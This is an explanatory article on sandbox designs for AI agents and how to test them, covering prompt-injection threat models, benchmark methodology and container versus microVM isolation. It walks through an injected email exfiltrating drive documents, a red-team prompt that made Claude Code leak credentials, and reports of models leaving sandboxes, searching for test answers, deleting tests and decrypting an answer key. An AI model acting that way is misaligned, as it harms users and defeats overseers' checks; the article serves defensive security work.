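# Sandboxing architectures for AI agents and their effect on security

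## What an agent sandbox is and what it has to stop

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Agents write and run code, answer email and edit documents. Because these actions affect real machines and accounts, developers usually confine an agent in a sandbox, an environment that limits what it can reach. The simplest design puts one boundary around everything the agent runs. Other designs use two or more sandboxes, and whether the extra boundaries add security depends on the harm they are meant to stop.

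### The agent loop and a running example

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends this prompt to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command. If it requests a tool call, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and the software sends the earlier history back to the model every time. An email that the agent opened in round three is therefore still in the prompt at round ninety, unless the software has condensed the history in between.

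The harness is the software around the model. It runs the loop, routes tool calls and holds the session's state. A tool is a function that the agent can call, such as a shell, a file editor or a mail service. The model receives each tool as a name, a short description and a list of parameters. It never runs anything itself. It outputs text that names a tool, and the harness either runs the call or blocks it.

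Many tools come from outside suppliers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface standard. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) explains that the company created the standard because every new data source had needed its own custom connection. An MCP server is a program that offers tools and data to agents. In the terms of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), the application that the user works with is the host, and a client inside the host keeps the connection to each server. The Model Context Protocol blog (2026) reported in July 2026 that the main MCP developer kits were downloaded close to half a billion times a month.

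A developer might give her coding agent access to a shell, her mailbox and her cloud drive. When a customer emails her a bug report, she asks the agent to read it, fix the code, and reply with the current specification attached from the drive. This ordinary request needs all three tools. The mailbox and drive are taken from an example in *ISOLATEGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024), in which a user attaches a cloud file to an email reply.

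### What a sandbox limits

Without a sandbox, a coding agent on the developer's machine can do whatever she can do there. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats this inherited permission as the root of the problem. A sandbox replaces it with narrower limits on four things:

- processes: which programs the agent's code can start, see or interfere with;
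- files: which ones it can read, and which it can change;
- network: which addresses it can contact;
- credentials: which passwords, keys and access tokens are present at all.

Vendors set these limits differently. The sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allows reading, allows writing only inside the project folder, and blocks network access by default, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. NVIDIA's security team lists three controls as mandatory: restricted network access, no writing outside the project folder, and no writing to the agent's own configuration files anywhere. It recommends, but does not require, blocking reads outside the folder. This ranking makes some sense, because an agent that can't contact anyone can't send out the secrets it reads.

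A sandbox may also cover only some of an agent's tools. Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox applies only to the built-in shell tool, and tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. If the agent reached the developer's mailbox and drive through MCP servers, the sandbox would cover only the shell, one of its three tools.

All these limits apply the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should have only the permissions the job requires. The principle goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 article *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One way to apply it is to keep credentials outside the sandbox, since a key that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it.

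### Why the limit has to sit outside the model

The developer could instead write "never send company files to strangers" in the agent's instructions. That rule would be in the same prompt as the customer's mail, and it would work only if the model's output followed it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this with an older attack in which outsiders slip commands into a database through a web form. Programmers can prevent that attack by marking the outsider's text as data, which the database will then never execute. Language models have no equivalent, because they predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything before it and enforce no boundary between instructions and data. David C concludes that the weakness may never go away entirely, and that designers should rely more on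 deterministic safeguards that contain no language model.

Training greatly reduces the risk. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts. After 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses, the success rate was around 5 to 6%. These are a vendor's figures for its own model, but even if they are accurate, some risk remains, because an attacker who can send the developer one email can send her a hundred. A network rule that blocks an address blocks it on every attempt, provided the rule is correct and the software enforcing it has no flaw.

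A limit's effectiveness also depends on how far outside the model it is enforced. A harness can inspect each command before running it, but if the command starts another program, the harness can't monitor what that program does. An attacker can therefore use a permitted tool to reach a forbidden one. Operating-system limits cover every process in the sandbox, however it started, which is why NVIDIA calls application-level checks insufficient.

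### Three sources of harm

Anthropic sorts the dangers by origin: the user, the model, and outside attackers. A sandbox helps against all three, to different degrees.

A user may direct the agent to do damage out of malice, or may run a destructive command without understanding it. The sandbox confines the damage to what is inside it. It does not stop harmful work that needs no outside access, and it protects little if the user can waive its limits. Claude Code originally asked for permission before each risky step, and users approved roughly 93% of the prompts. Users who approve that often are probably not reading the prompts closely. Anthropic's later operating-system sandbox cut prompts by 84%, because the agent could work freely within fixed limits. For users who cannot judge a shell command, Anthropic argues for a boundary that an administrator sets and nobody can override in the moment.

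The model may take a harmful action that no one requested. Anthropic has seen its models leave a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. More capable models make fewer plain mistakes, but they are also better at finding routes that nobody thought to block. So the sandbox has to withstand an agent that tries other routes when one fails. The sandbox does not protect the contents of the project folder. An agent can stay within every limit and still leave the customer's bug in place by deleting the test that exposes it.

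Outside attackers work through whatever the agent reads or connects to. They can attack the harness or the network filter with conventional methods, or use prompt injection, placing text in what the agent reads to make it follow their instructions. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta et al., 2025) distinguishes direct injection, where the instructions are in the user's prompt, from indirect injection, where they are in outside material such as a web page or a document.

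These categories overlap in practice. In February 2026, in an internal exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into pasting a prepared prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step had the agent read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and the agent sent the credentials out 24 times. The instructions came from a legitimate user, so a filter for suspicious input had nothing to detect. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have helped, through a file limit that hid the credentials or a network limit that blocked the transfer. Anthropic reports no second run with these limits switched on, so the conclusion is an inference from how they work, though a strong one.

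### One prompt injection under a single sandbox

Now suppose the "customer" who mailed the developer is an attacker, and the bug report contains a passage addressed to the agent. All three tools and their access tokens are in the same sandbox.

The agent opens the email because the developer asked it to, and the harness appends the text to the prompt, next to her request. If the injection works, the model's next tool call follows the attacker's instructions and searches the drive for documents unrelated to the bug. The drive accepts the call because the token is valid. The harness adds the documents to the prompt, and another call sends them out in a reply to the email. Wu and colleagues describe this danger for an assistant with access to a mailbox and a drive. A real example is the EchoLeak exploit of mid-2025, which Chhabra and colleagues recount. It used emails to make Microsoft's Copilot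 assistant leak sensitive data without any action by the user.

The agent never escapes in this sequence, meaning it never reaches anything the sandbox's rules were meant to keep out of reach. Every call goes to a permitted tool with a valid token. The damage depends on the blast radius, which is everything a compromised component can read, change or contact. David C suggests a simple way to estimate it, which is to assume the worst that could follow from handing the attacker the tools directly. For the developer's agent, which has full rights on each account, the worst case is as follows.

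| Tool | Can read | Can change | Can contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | The project's code and any key stored in the sandbox | Code, build scripts and, unless a rule protects them, the agent's configuration files | Any address that the network rules permit |
| Mailbox | All mail that the token covers | Messages, by deleting them or sending new ones in her name | Anyone with an email address |
| Cloud drive | All documents that the token covers | Documents and their sharing settings | Anyone with whom the drive can share a file |

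The configuration files are a bigger risk than their size suggests. Some define commands that run automatically, often outside the sandbox, and others hold instructions that the agent loads each time it starts, so one successful injection can outlast the session. The single sandbox does protect the rest of her machine, including her other projects and her browser, as well as her colleagues' systems on the same network. That protection is useful, but this attacker was not after any of those things.

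Least privilege alone does not solve the developer's problem. She can make the drive read-only, since the task only needs to fetch a file. But the task also needs to read a stranger's mail, read company documents and send a reply, and a single sandbox must combine the permissions for all three. David C cites a stricter rule, from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An agent that followed this rule would lose access to the drive when it opened the bug report, and could not finish the job. The part that reads the mail therefore has to be separate from the part that holds the documents.

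### Four layouts

A single-sandbox design puts the harness, the shell, the other tools and their tokens inside one boundary. It is easy to build because it resembles working on an ordinary computer. OpenAI's developer guide *Sandbox Agents* describes it as convenient for prototypes. But the harness's secrets then share a space with code that the model wrote. The documentation of LangChain, which makes software for building agents, lists as one drawback that the keys for outside services have to be inside the sandbox.

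The next layout separates the harness from execution. The shell and files stay in the sandbox, while the loop, credentials, approvals and logs are handled outside it. *The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes* (Chase, 2026) calls this layout "sandbox as tool" and the single-boundary layout "agent in sandbox". In the developer's case, hostile code in the shell could no longer read the mailbox token or tamper with the logs. The injected mail would still reach the model, which could still request documents from the drive. This layout therefore shrinks only the shell's row of the table.

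With one sandbox per tool, the mailbox, the drive and the shell each get their own environment, and anything that passes between them goes through a controlled channel. Wu and colleagues go further and give each app its own instance of the language model, so one instance reads the mail and another holds the documents. The injection then has to get through the channel as well. It may still succeed, because the channel has to allow some requests to send files from the drive to the mailbox, which the developer wanted the agent to do.

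Nested sandboxes put one boundary inside another, so an action must pass both. NVIDIA recommends running the sandbox inside a virtual machine, which has its own kernel (the core of an operating system), in case an attacker breaks through the kernel that enforces the inner limits.

"Two sandboxes" can therefore mean sandboxes side by side or one inside the other. Side-by-side sandboxes limit how far a compromise in one part of the agent system spreads to the others. Nested sandboxes protect what lies outside both if the inner boundary breaks. Putting the developer's single sandbox inside a virtual machine would not protect against the hostile mail, because the mailbox and the drive would still share a sandbox. Three containers side by side on one kernel would all be at risk from a single flaw in that kernel. A product can combine the two arrangements, but evidence that one works is little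 evidence that the other does.

Isolating programs that run side by side has a long history. Web browsers at first relied on access rules to keep one site from reading another's data. When those proved inadequate, browser makers added sandboxes and separate processes, most recently Chrome's Site Isolation. Phone systems likewise isolate each app from the system and from other apps, with defined interfaces for communication, whereas programs on a traditional desktop run with all the user's privileges. Wu and colleagues take browsers and phones as their models but explain why agent systems can't copy them exactly. Agent tools need the user's wider context to be useful, they call on one another constantly, and much of what passes between them is natural language. A phone can check an app's request against a fixed format, but an agent sandbox may have to judge a request written in plain English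 by a model that has just read an attacker's email.

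## How single and separate sandboxes are compared

To compare single and separate sandboxes usefully, testers need to know why an attack failed. Suppose the developer puts her mailbox and her cloud drive in separate sandboxes and sends herself the hostile bug report again. If no documents leak, the new layout may have stopped the attack, but the model may also have ignored the report's instructions this time, or the mailbox may have stopped working.

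### Holding everything else constant

Both versions of the agent should use the same model and tools, do the same tasks and face the same attacks. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *AgentDojo*, a test suite for prompt injection, that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's goal. A new layout tested with a weaker model would therefore look safer than it is. The wording of the attack also matters. With the defence unchanged, an injection aimed at OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded 45.8% of the time when it addressed "the model" and 23.7% when it wrongly called the model Claude.

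Both setups also need the same tools. If the developer removes the drive's sharing function when she separates the drive from the mailbox, some attacks will fail only because that function is missing.

A test of two boundaries needs four arms: neither boundary, each one alone, and both together. Suppose the developer is considering an egress proxy, which checks every outgoing network request against a policy, and a separate sandbox for the drive. The numbers below are invented results for 100 attempts to steal documents.

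| Arm | Successful attacks out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 60 |
| Drive sandbox only | 20 |
| Egress proxy only | 30 |
| Both | Anywhere from 0 to 20 |

With both the drive sandbox and the proxy in place, 20 attacks still succeed if every attack that gets past the drive sandbox also gets past the proxy. About 10 succeed if the two fail independently, and none succeed if each stops everything the other misses. A tester who ran only the "neither" and "both" configurations might credit both boundaries with a fall from 60 to 20, although the proxy had added nothing. The combined figure could rise above 20 if a flaw in the proxy gave attackers a new way in.

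### Four rates

Each arm needs four measurements:

- Attack success rate: the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal.
- Escape rate: the share of attempts in which the agent escapes from a sandbox.
- Task success without attack: the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when nobody interferes.
- Task success under attack: the share of attacked tasks that the agent completes with no harmful side effects. An agent that sends the right reply and leaks a document along the way does not count.

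An attack can succeed without the agent escaping its sandbox, as with the hostile bug report. An agent could also break out of a container and find nothing its attacker wanted. Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench*, a set of containment tests, tests these outcomes separately, with eight challenges on escaping from containers, three on sending data past network filters and four on finding planted credentials.

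A sandbox that blocks every tool call scores 0% on both attack success and escape, but it also completes no tasks that need a tool, so the other two rates have to be reported alongside these. Milder forms of this problem occur in practice. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a detector that stopped the agent whenever a tool's output looked like an injection. It raised so many false alarms that task success fell significantly even without an attack.

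Their tool filter did better, lowering the attack success rate to 7.5% by making the model choose the tools it needed before it read any untrusted data. The filter worked mostly because many tasks only read data, while the attacks had to write or send something. In 17% of the test cases, though, the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack. The developer's request has the same problem because it includes sending a reply.

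### Three kinds of test

A tester can replace the model with a script of the tool calls that a hijacked agent would make. This assumes the agent is already hijacked, so the result depends only on the sandbox boundaries. The test measures what a hijacked agent could reach but doesn't estimate how often agents are hijacked. It works well for comparing single and separate sandboxes because both are tested with the same calls.

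An injection test plants the attacker's text where the agent will read it and lets the model respond. It measures how often the attack works against the model and sandbox together, so a low rate may be due entirely to the model. If the model follows only two injections in a hundred, only those two trials test the sandbox. Testers should therefore report how often the model tried to carry out the attacker's instructions as well as how often it succeeded.

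In an escape test, the tester tells the model to break out of its sandbox. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paper *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* introduced SandboxEscapeBench, an escape benchmark for containers, in March 2026. Such a test shows whether a given model can find and use a weakness in a given sandbox, but not how often the model would try to escape during ordinary work.

A capable model can also interfere with the test. Anthropic has seen a Claude model work out which benchmark it was running on and decrypt the answer key. The tester's records and scoring should therefore be out of the agent's reach, because an agent that escapes the sandbox could otherwise alter the evidence of its escape.

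### What AgentDojo tests and what it leaves out

AgentDojo tests how well agents resist prompt injection. Its original version had 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The workspace has an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive, much like the developer's agent. Debenedetti and colleagues paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting, which gave 629 security cases. After each run, they used ordinary code to check the final state of the simulated accounts, for instance whether an email had been sent. They didn't use a language model as the judge because a good injection might fool it too.

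The suite is still in use and has grown. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 combinations in it and describes a useful control, in which researchers also give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. If the agent fails even then, a failed attack is not evidence that the defence worked.

AgentDojo's tasks may understate how much some defences reduce an agent's ability to do its work. *StepGuard* (2026) also uses AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, in which some instructions in outside material are helpful. An agent that ignored every instruction in an email or a web page would be hard to hijack but would fail some of these tasks.

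AgentDojo does not test isolation at the operating-system level. The agent's tools are Python functions that read and change mock data, so an attacker has no container to escape and no kernel flaw to exploit. Putting the mailbox and the drive in separate containers would not change the results unless the design also changed which calls the agent could make or what information passed between the tools.

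Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) propose in *AI Sandboxes* that a claim about a deployed system can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs. The claim that separate containers protect the developer's documents needs evidence about both injected requests and container isolation. Even a good AgentDojo score provides evidence only about injected requests.

### What zero successes can show

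Tests of sandboxes often end with no successful attacks, and a small test can end that way by luck. The Wilson interval, a standard way to put a range around a measured rate, shows how much room remains. For an observed rate p̂ in n trials, the ends of the interval are the values of p at which

|p̂ − p| = z√(p(1 − p)/n),

where z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. With no successes, p̂ is 0. Squaring both sides and dividing by p gives p = z²(1 − p)/n, so the upper end is

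p = z²/(n + z²).

Since z² is about 3.84, the upper end after five trials without a success is 3.84/8.84, or about 43%. It falls to about 16% after 20 such trials and about 4% after 100. An upper end of 1% requires 381 trials with no success. In the injection test where the model followed the attacker only twice, n for the sandbox is 2, and the upper end is 66%.

Small tests make it hard to compare two designs. Suppose 3 of 20 attacks succeed against a single sandbox and none of 20 succeed against separate ones. If the designs were equally safe, all three successes would still be against the same design about 23% of the time. The gap between 15% and 0%, though large, is therefore only weak evidence that separate sandboxes are safer.

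The formula also assumes independent trials. AgentDojo's original 629 cases came from only 27 attacker goals, so they are weaker evidence about new goals than 629 unrelated attacks would be. Repeating a scripted attack on a fixed network rule adds almost no information because the result will normally be the same each time, so a tester learns more by trying different attacks.

### Fixed and adaptive attackers

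A fixed attacker works through a prepared list of attacks, while an adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack until it works. Debenedetti and colleagues approximated an adaptive attacker by taking the most effective of four wordings for each task, which raised the success rate by another 10%. They also found that repeating the user's request after every tool call was a reasonable defence against their own attack, but expected it to fail if an injection included an instruction to ignore later instructions.

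An attacker who makes more attempts is more likely to succeed, even without learning from them. Anthropic reported a 0.1% success rate for a single attempt on Claude Opus 4.7. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would have a nearly 10% chance of at least one success. That is higher than the 5 to 6% Anthropic reported after 100 adaptive attempts, so these figures can't show how much adapting helped.

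Adaptive attacks complicate the rule that both designs should face the same attacks. If a tester develops injections against the single sandbox and reuses them against the separate ones, the separate design has an unfair advantage because nobody has adapted the attacks to it. The tester should keep the attacker's goal, knowledge and number of attempts the same for both designs, but let the wording of the injections change. Against the developer's separate sandboxes, for example, an attacker would probably try to disguise the theft as the ordinary request to attach a specification.

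### Grading a sandbox by its design

Attack tests take time, and buyers often want a quicker way to compare products. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from August 2025, describes a scheme with three axes. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model can use and whether it can run code. Host isolation keeps the model from escaping to the host machine or damaging it. Network isolation controls the model's contact with outside systems. AISI designed the scheme for people who test AI models and have to match the sandbox to the risks of each test. Treating the axes separately is sensible because a strong virtual machine with an open network connection has good host isolation but poor network isolation.

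The scheme that georgebuilds, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, published in March 2026 is more detailed. It has seven layers: compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over destructive actions, and logging. Each layer gets a strength score, which TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, spells out:

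- 0: there is no limit.
- 1: the limit is cooperative, and a program can ignore it.
- 2: software enforces the limit; a program inside can't bypass it, but an operator could reconfigure it.
- 3: the kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can lift it once it is in place.
- 4: the protected resource does not exist inside the sandbox.

Further scores record how finely an operator can set each limit and which systems the product runs on. E2B, a service that runs agents' code in small virtual machines, gets a 4 for compute isolation but a 1 for credentials, because the agent can read any secrets placed in its environment. Under the taxonomy's rules, a product addresses data theft only if it scores at least 2 on each of files, network and credentials, so E2B on its own does not.

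The scores are weaker evidence than they look. According to TechRadar, nearly all of them came from reading documentation, without hands-on tests. To combine products, georgebuilds takes the higher score on each layer, so E2B passes the data-theft rule when combined with Warden, a tool that scores 2 on credentials. That result is calculated rather than obtained by attacking the combination. Under this method, a second boundary of equal strength adds nothing to the score, since the higher of 3 and 3 is still 3. The seven layers also don't cover whether the mailbox and the drive share a sandbox, so the developer's agent could pass the data-theft rule and still mail her documents to the attacker through permitted tools.

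In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) measured five products on six properties. They did not combine the results into one score, because operators differ in what they need to protect. They also allowed an "inconclusive" verdict, which counted as neither a pass nor a fail. To test whether defences can be combined, they added protective layers and checked whether each product still worked. This shows whether the layers are compatible with the product, but not how many more attacks they would stop.

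### Comparisons that researchers have not run

Rashidi's July 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, sorts 39 papers by the mechanism they study. Five propose isolation designs, including Wu and colleagues' separate sandbox for each app. Another six propose access control, which decides what each agent or tool may do. None of the eleven tests its mechanism against one from the other group on a shared benchmark, and no paper in the collection tests the two approaches together. The papers therefore don't show which approach stops more of the same attacks, or whether combining them stops more than either alone.

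Rashidi also found that the papers in both groups test their defences on attacks their own authors built. Results can look much worse when the tests target rules in actual use. In one study he covers, a language model searched for ways around 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that developers had published on GitHub. Depending on the kind of bypass, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists proved fragile.

The survey is limited because Rashidi worked alone, did not search exhaustively, and did not repeat any of the experiments. By his descriptions, two of the five isolation papers are mainly about other matters, one on letting a human take over from the agent and the other on restoring earlier states quickly. Fewer of the designs would therefore be expected in a security comparison. The lack of a comparison is still a problem for anyone choosing between the approaches.

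Rashidi suggests running a few mechanisms from each group against SandboxEscapeBench, or against RedCode, a benchmark of risky code. This would be a good start, but a container escape test would barely exercise a system that controls access to a mailbox. A fair comparison would need a test that includes both hostile email and a container that can be escaped.

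## Containers, user-space kernels and virtual machines

How hard a sandbox is to escape depends largely on its engine, the software between the agent's code and the host machine. Suppose the developer's coding agent writes a test script that opens a settings file in the project folder. The script cannot read the disk directly, so it has to make a system call, which is a request to a kernel. The common engines differ in which kernel handles the request and how much other code the request passes through first.

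### One file read under four kinds of isolation

In a process sandbox, the script is an ordinary process on the host with extra limits. On Linux, seccomp filters system calls. It can block a whole type of call, but it can't restrict access to particular files, because it receives only the memory address of the file's name. Landlock fills that gap by limiting which folders a process may read or change. Bubblewrap gives the process a private view of the file system that leaves out most folders. On a Mac, Seatbelt checks each request against a profile of permitted actions. *AI Code Sandbox Security Showdown* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the command-line version of Codex as a combination of Landlock and Seatbelt.

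When the script opens the settings file, its call goes straight to the host's kernel. The kernel runs the seccomp filter, looks up the file, applies the Landlock rules and reads the data through its file-system and disk code. The boundary holds only if the rules are correct and the script can't exploit a bug in any part of the host kernel it can still call.

A container also relies on the host's kernel, but changes more of what the script can see. Like Bubblewrap, it uses namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a group of processes its own files, process list and network connections. A program called a runtime, often runc, sets up the namespaces before the script starts. The script's call then goes to the host kernel, which looks for the settings file in the container's own file tree and reads it from the host's disk. The runtime also has to be free of faults. Rashidi describes a runc flaw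 from 2024, known as Leaky Vessels, in which the runtime left open a reference to a host directory that a specially prepared container could use to reach the host's files.

gVisor puts a second kernel in between. Its main component, the Sentry, is an ordinary program on the host that carries out Linux system calls itself. The script's call goes to the Sentry, which works out which file the script wants and whether it may have it. The Sentry then gets the data from the host kernel, using a short list of calls that its own seccomp filter permits. To take over the host, an attacker would usually need a fault in the Sentry and then another in the host code behind that short list. A single mistake in the Sentry can still reveal information about the host.

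A microVM has its own complete kernel, called the guest kernel, and the processor's virtualisation hardware keeps the microVM's memory separate from the host's. Firecracker is a program that creates and runs microVMs. The guest kernel handles the script's call and finds the file on a virtual disk. If the data is not already in the guest's memory, the guest kernel requests the blocks that hold it from the virtual disk, and Firecracker reads them from a disk image on the host, through the host's kernel.

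The guest kernel can have serious faults without exposing the host. Isolation depends on Firecracker's virtual devices, the part of the host kernel that runs virtual machines (KVM), the host functions that Firecracker calls, and the processor keeping guest and host memory separate. Kata Containers wraps a virtual machine so that ordinary container tools can start it. It often shares host folders instead of using a virtual disk. A file-sharing program on the host then handles the script's request, so that program must be secure too.

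### What a shared kernel puts at risk

Containers on the same machine each have their own view of its files, but they share one kernel, which stores those views as records in its memory. An attacker who takes control of the kernel from inside one container can change those records and reach the host and the other containers, however carefully the operator configured each container.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted about 3,500 published vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel over the 24 months to May 2026, compared with 11 in the five sandbox engines they studied. The comparison exaggerates the danger, because the kernel's developers register a vulnerability for almost any fix that might affect security, and many of the faults need hardware or settings that a sandbox doesn't offer. But some, such as CVE-2026-31431 in the kernel's cryptographic code, affect containers directly. A program in a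 microVM can use that flaw only against the guest kernel.

A virtual machine replaces a few hundred host system calls with a handful of virtual devices, which gives an attacker much less code to target, but that code has faults too. In May 2026 the developers of Cloud Hypervisor, another microVM engine, fixed a memory fault in its virtual disk, the component that would have served the script's file read. They warned in their advisory that an attacker could use the fault to escape fully to the host. Firecracker also had two flaws earlier that year. One let a guest write outside the memory allocated to a virtual device, and the other, in Firecracker's launcher, let an attacker overwrite files on the host. Nobody had published a complete escape using the device flaw, but Firecracker had seemed free of such flaws before 2026.

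### Five products compared

Andronchik and Lokhmakov quantified these differences by comparing five products on one Linux server with default settings. They assumed that a single operator was running hostile code on her own machine. They excluded attacks between customers of a shared service and attacks that infer secrets from the processor's timing and caches.

The study measured the attack surface by running two small jobs 100 times in each product and recording how many different system calls the engine made to the host. It also tested whether code in the sandbox could reach 14 kernel features linked to past attacks. A further 28 probes looked for host details the sandbox should have hidden.

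| Product and engine | Kind | Different host calls, light and heavy job | Calls the engine's filter permits | Risky features reachable, of 14 | Leaks, of 28 probes | Published flaws in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor) | microVM | 5 and 8 | Number unknown | 12 | 1 | 2, one a potential escape |
| E2B (Firecracker) | microVM | 13 and 13 | 55 | 7 | 0 | 2, both escape-class |
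| microsandbox (libkrun) | microVM | 22 and 25 | No filter | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| gVisor (runsc) | User-space kernel | 33 and 41 | 84 | 5 | 2 | 3, no escapes |
| Daytona (runc) | Container | 57 and 62 | No filter | 11 | 10 | 4, all escapes |

The number of different host calls closely follows the kind of engine, but the number of risky features doesn't. Arrakis has more risky features than Daytona's container, partly because it lets ordinary programs in the guest reach the interface for creating further virtual machines. These counts aren't directly comparable, because a risky feature in Daytona belongs to the host's kernel, while one in a microVM generally belongs to the guest's. An attacker who exploits a feature of the guest's kernel is still inside the virtual machine. A reachable feature also isn't necessarily exploitable.

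Daytona is not representative of containers in general. It starts its containers in privileged mode, which switches off Docker's default seccomp filter and several other protections. Operators can't add five of the seven protections examined without changing Daytona's source code. On the three microVM products, operators can apparently add every protection that applied to the test machine, but this was mostly inferred from source code, without confirming that the products would still run.

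The leaks matter because they help an attacker plan. Daytona exposed the host's exact kernel version, which narrows down the flaws worth trying, and its disk serial numbers, which identify the machine across sessions. gVisor exposed the host's total memory and model name. Arrakis exposed only the processor brand, and an operator can turn off that disclosure.

### Old flaws and undiscovered ones

The vulnerability record is consistent with the account of the file read. All four of runc's recent flaws were container escapes, as were 13 of the 16 in its history. Several came from the delicate work of setting up a container's file system on a shared kernel. Of gVisor's three flaws, two were information leaks and one was a fault that stayed inside the sandbox.

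libkrun's zero looks best and is probably the least informative number in the table. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no published flaws, no public fuzzing and no independent study of it. (Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs to provoke faults.) They therefore left libkrun out of that ranking.

Of the five engines, only gVisor has continuous fuzzing with public results. Cloud Hypervisor has 18 fuzzing programs, but its automated checks compile them without running them. One covers the virtual disk, where an outside auditor found the 2026 escape flaw by hand. Runc has two narrow fuzzing programs. Firecracker has no public ones, although Amazon may well fuzz it privately.

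gVisor's low count of publicly numbered flaws could understate how many it has had, because faults that the fuzzer caught early may never have received a public number. Its developers also tend to fix a fault before publishing it. In the four most recent cases, they published it about five to fifteen months after the fix. This helps anyone running an up-to-date copy, because the fix arrives before attackers can read about the flaw.

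Whether a sandbox engine has the latest fixes depends more on the product that uses it than on the engine's developers. The developers of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor nearly always released a fix on the day they announced the flaw. Yet in May 2026 Arrakis was still using a version of Cloud Hypervisor it had adopted 471 days earlier, and had skipped 12 releases, including the one that fixed the virtual disk flaw. The self-hosted version of E2B had kept the same Firecracker build for 399 days, and still lacked the fix for the device flaw 44 days after that fix was released. Daytona, which has the weakest isolation of the five, had all of runc's recent fixes. An attacker who knows of a published escape may therefore find it easier to break out of an outdated microVM than an up-to-date container. These figures are for one date, and a single update would change them.

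Only gVisor fully met the paper's standard for resisting escape, and none of the five products met all four standards, which cover escape, leaks, added protections and patching. The escape standard is based on published flaws, fuzzing and filters. The evaluation did not include attempts to break out of the products, so its result is a judgement about likely weakness, not a measured success rate. It also did not test Kata or the process sandboxes. An announced second part is to cover default settings, network controls and the handling of secrets, but it has apparently not appeared yet.

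### What isolation costs

The study's six measurements don't cover speed or memory, and no recent test seems to compare the start-up time, memory use and running overhead of all these engines on the same agent workload. Some drawbacks follow from the designs. gVisor intercepts every system call, which slows a script that opens thousands of small files more than one that mainly calculates. It also lacks a few newer Linux features, so programs that depend on them get an error. Each microVM holds a guest kernel in memory.

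The best recent timings are for saving and restoring a sandbox. An agent that tries several repairs for one bug has to return to an earlier state after each failure, and a developer who trains agents may need dozens of copies of the same starting point. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du et al., 2026) timed two microVM products while agents searched for solutions to coding problems in this way. E2B took 1,072 milliseconds to save a running sandbox and 425 to restore it, while CubeSandbox took 840 and 644. A second hardly matters in one long job, but in a search that saves after nearly every action, saving and restoring took up 39 to 51% of the total time in the paper's comparison systems.

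DeltaBox runs inside a Firecracker microVM and saves only what has changed. In the workload measured, one step changed an average of 12.2% of the process's memory and about 0.005% of its files. To save the files, DeltaBox freezes the layer that the agent has been writing to and puts an empty one on top. To save the memory, it keeps a paused copy of the process, which shares every unchanged page with the running one. The saved files and memory have to match, because a process whose memory refers to a file that is no longer on the disk will behave unpredictably.

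DeltaBox takes 10.83 milliseconds to save a checkpoint, and does so while the agent waits for the model's next reply. Restoring one takes 1.86 milliseconds on average, or 9.29 if the paused copy is no longer in memory and DeltaBox has to use the copy on disk. This reduced the share of time spent on saving and restoring to 1 to 2%. However, the paused copies take up memory, and without a limit on them, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints.

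The speed comes with weaker separation between attempts. E2B and CubeSandbox usually give each line of attempts its own virtual machine, whereas DeltaBox keeps many lines in one virtual machine, where they share a guest kernel and the files outside the project. Code that took over that kernel could interfere with the other attempts, though it would still have to get past Firecracker to reach the host. This trade-off seems reasonable when all the attempts belong to one developer and one task, but bad when they belong to different customers.

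### Undoing damage instead of preventing it

A sandbox with fast rollback can also protect against an agent's mistakes by reversing them. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, borrows the idea of a database transaction, in which a change takes effect completely or not at all. The system runs read-only commands, blocks those on a list of destructive commands, and copies the workspace before running any others. If a command run after copying reports an error, the system restores the copy.

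Yan reports that the system blocked 100% of the destructive commands and rolled back 100% of the failures. Each figure is based on 20 attempts, so the true failure rate could be as high as about 16% even if the attempts were independent. The attempts came from only ten scenarios, five of them adversarial. Yan tested his own system on a single agent, whose model had about 26 million parameters, far fewer than the models behind commercial coding agents. He planned to compare the system with Google's Gemini CLI, but Gemini CLI stopped at a sign-in request, so the paper contains no comparison with another sandbox.

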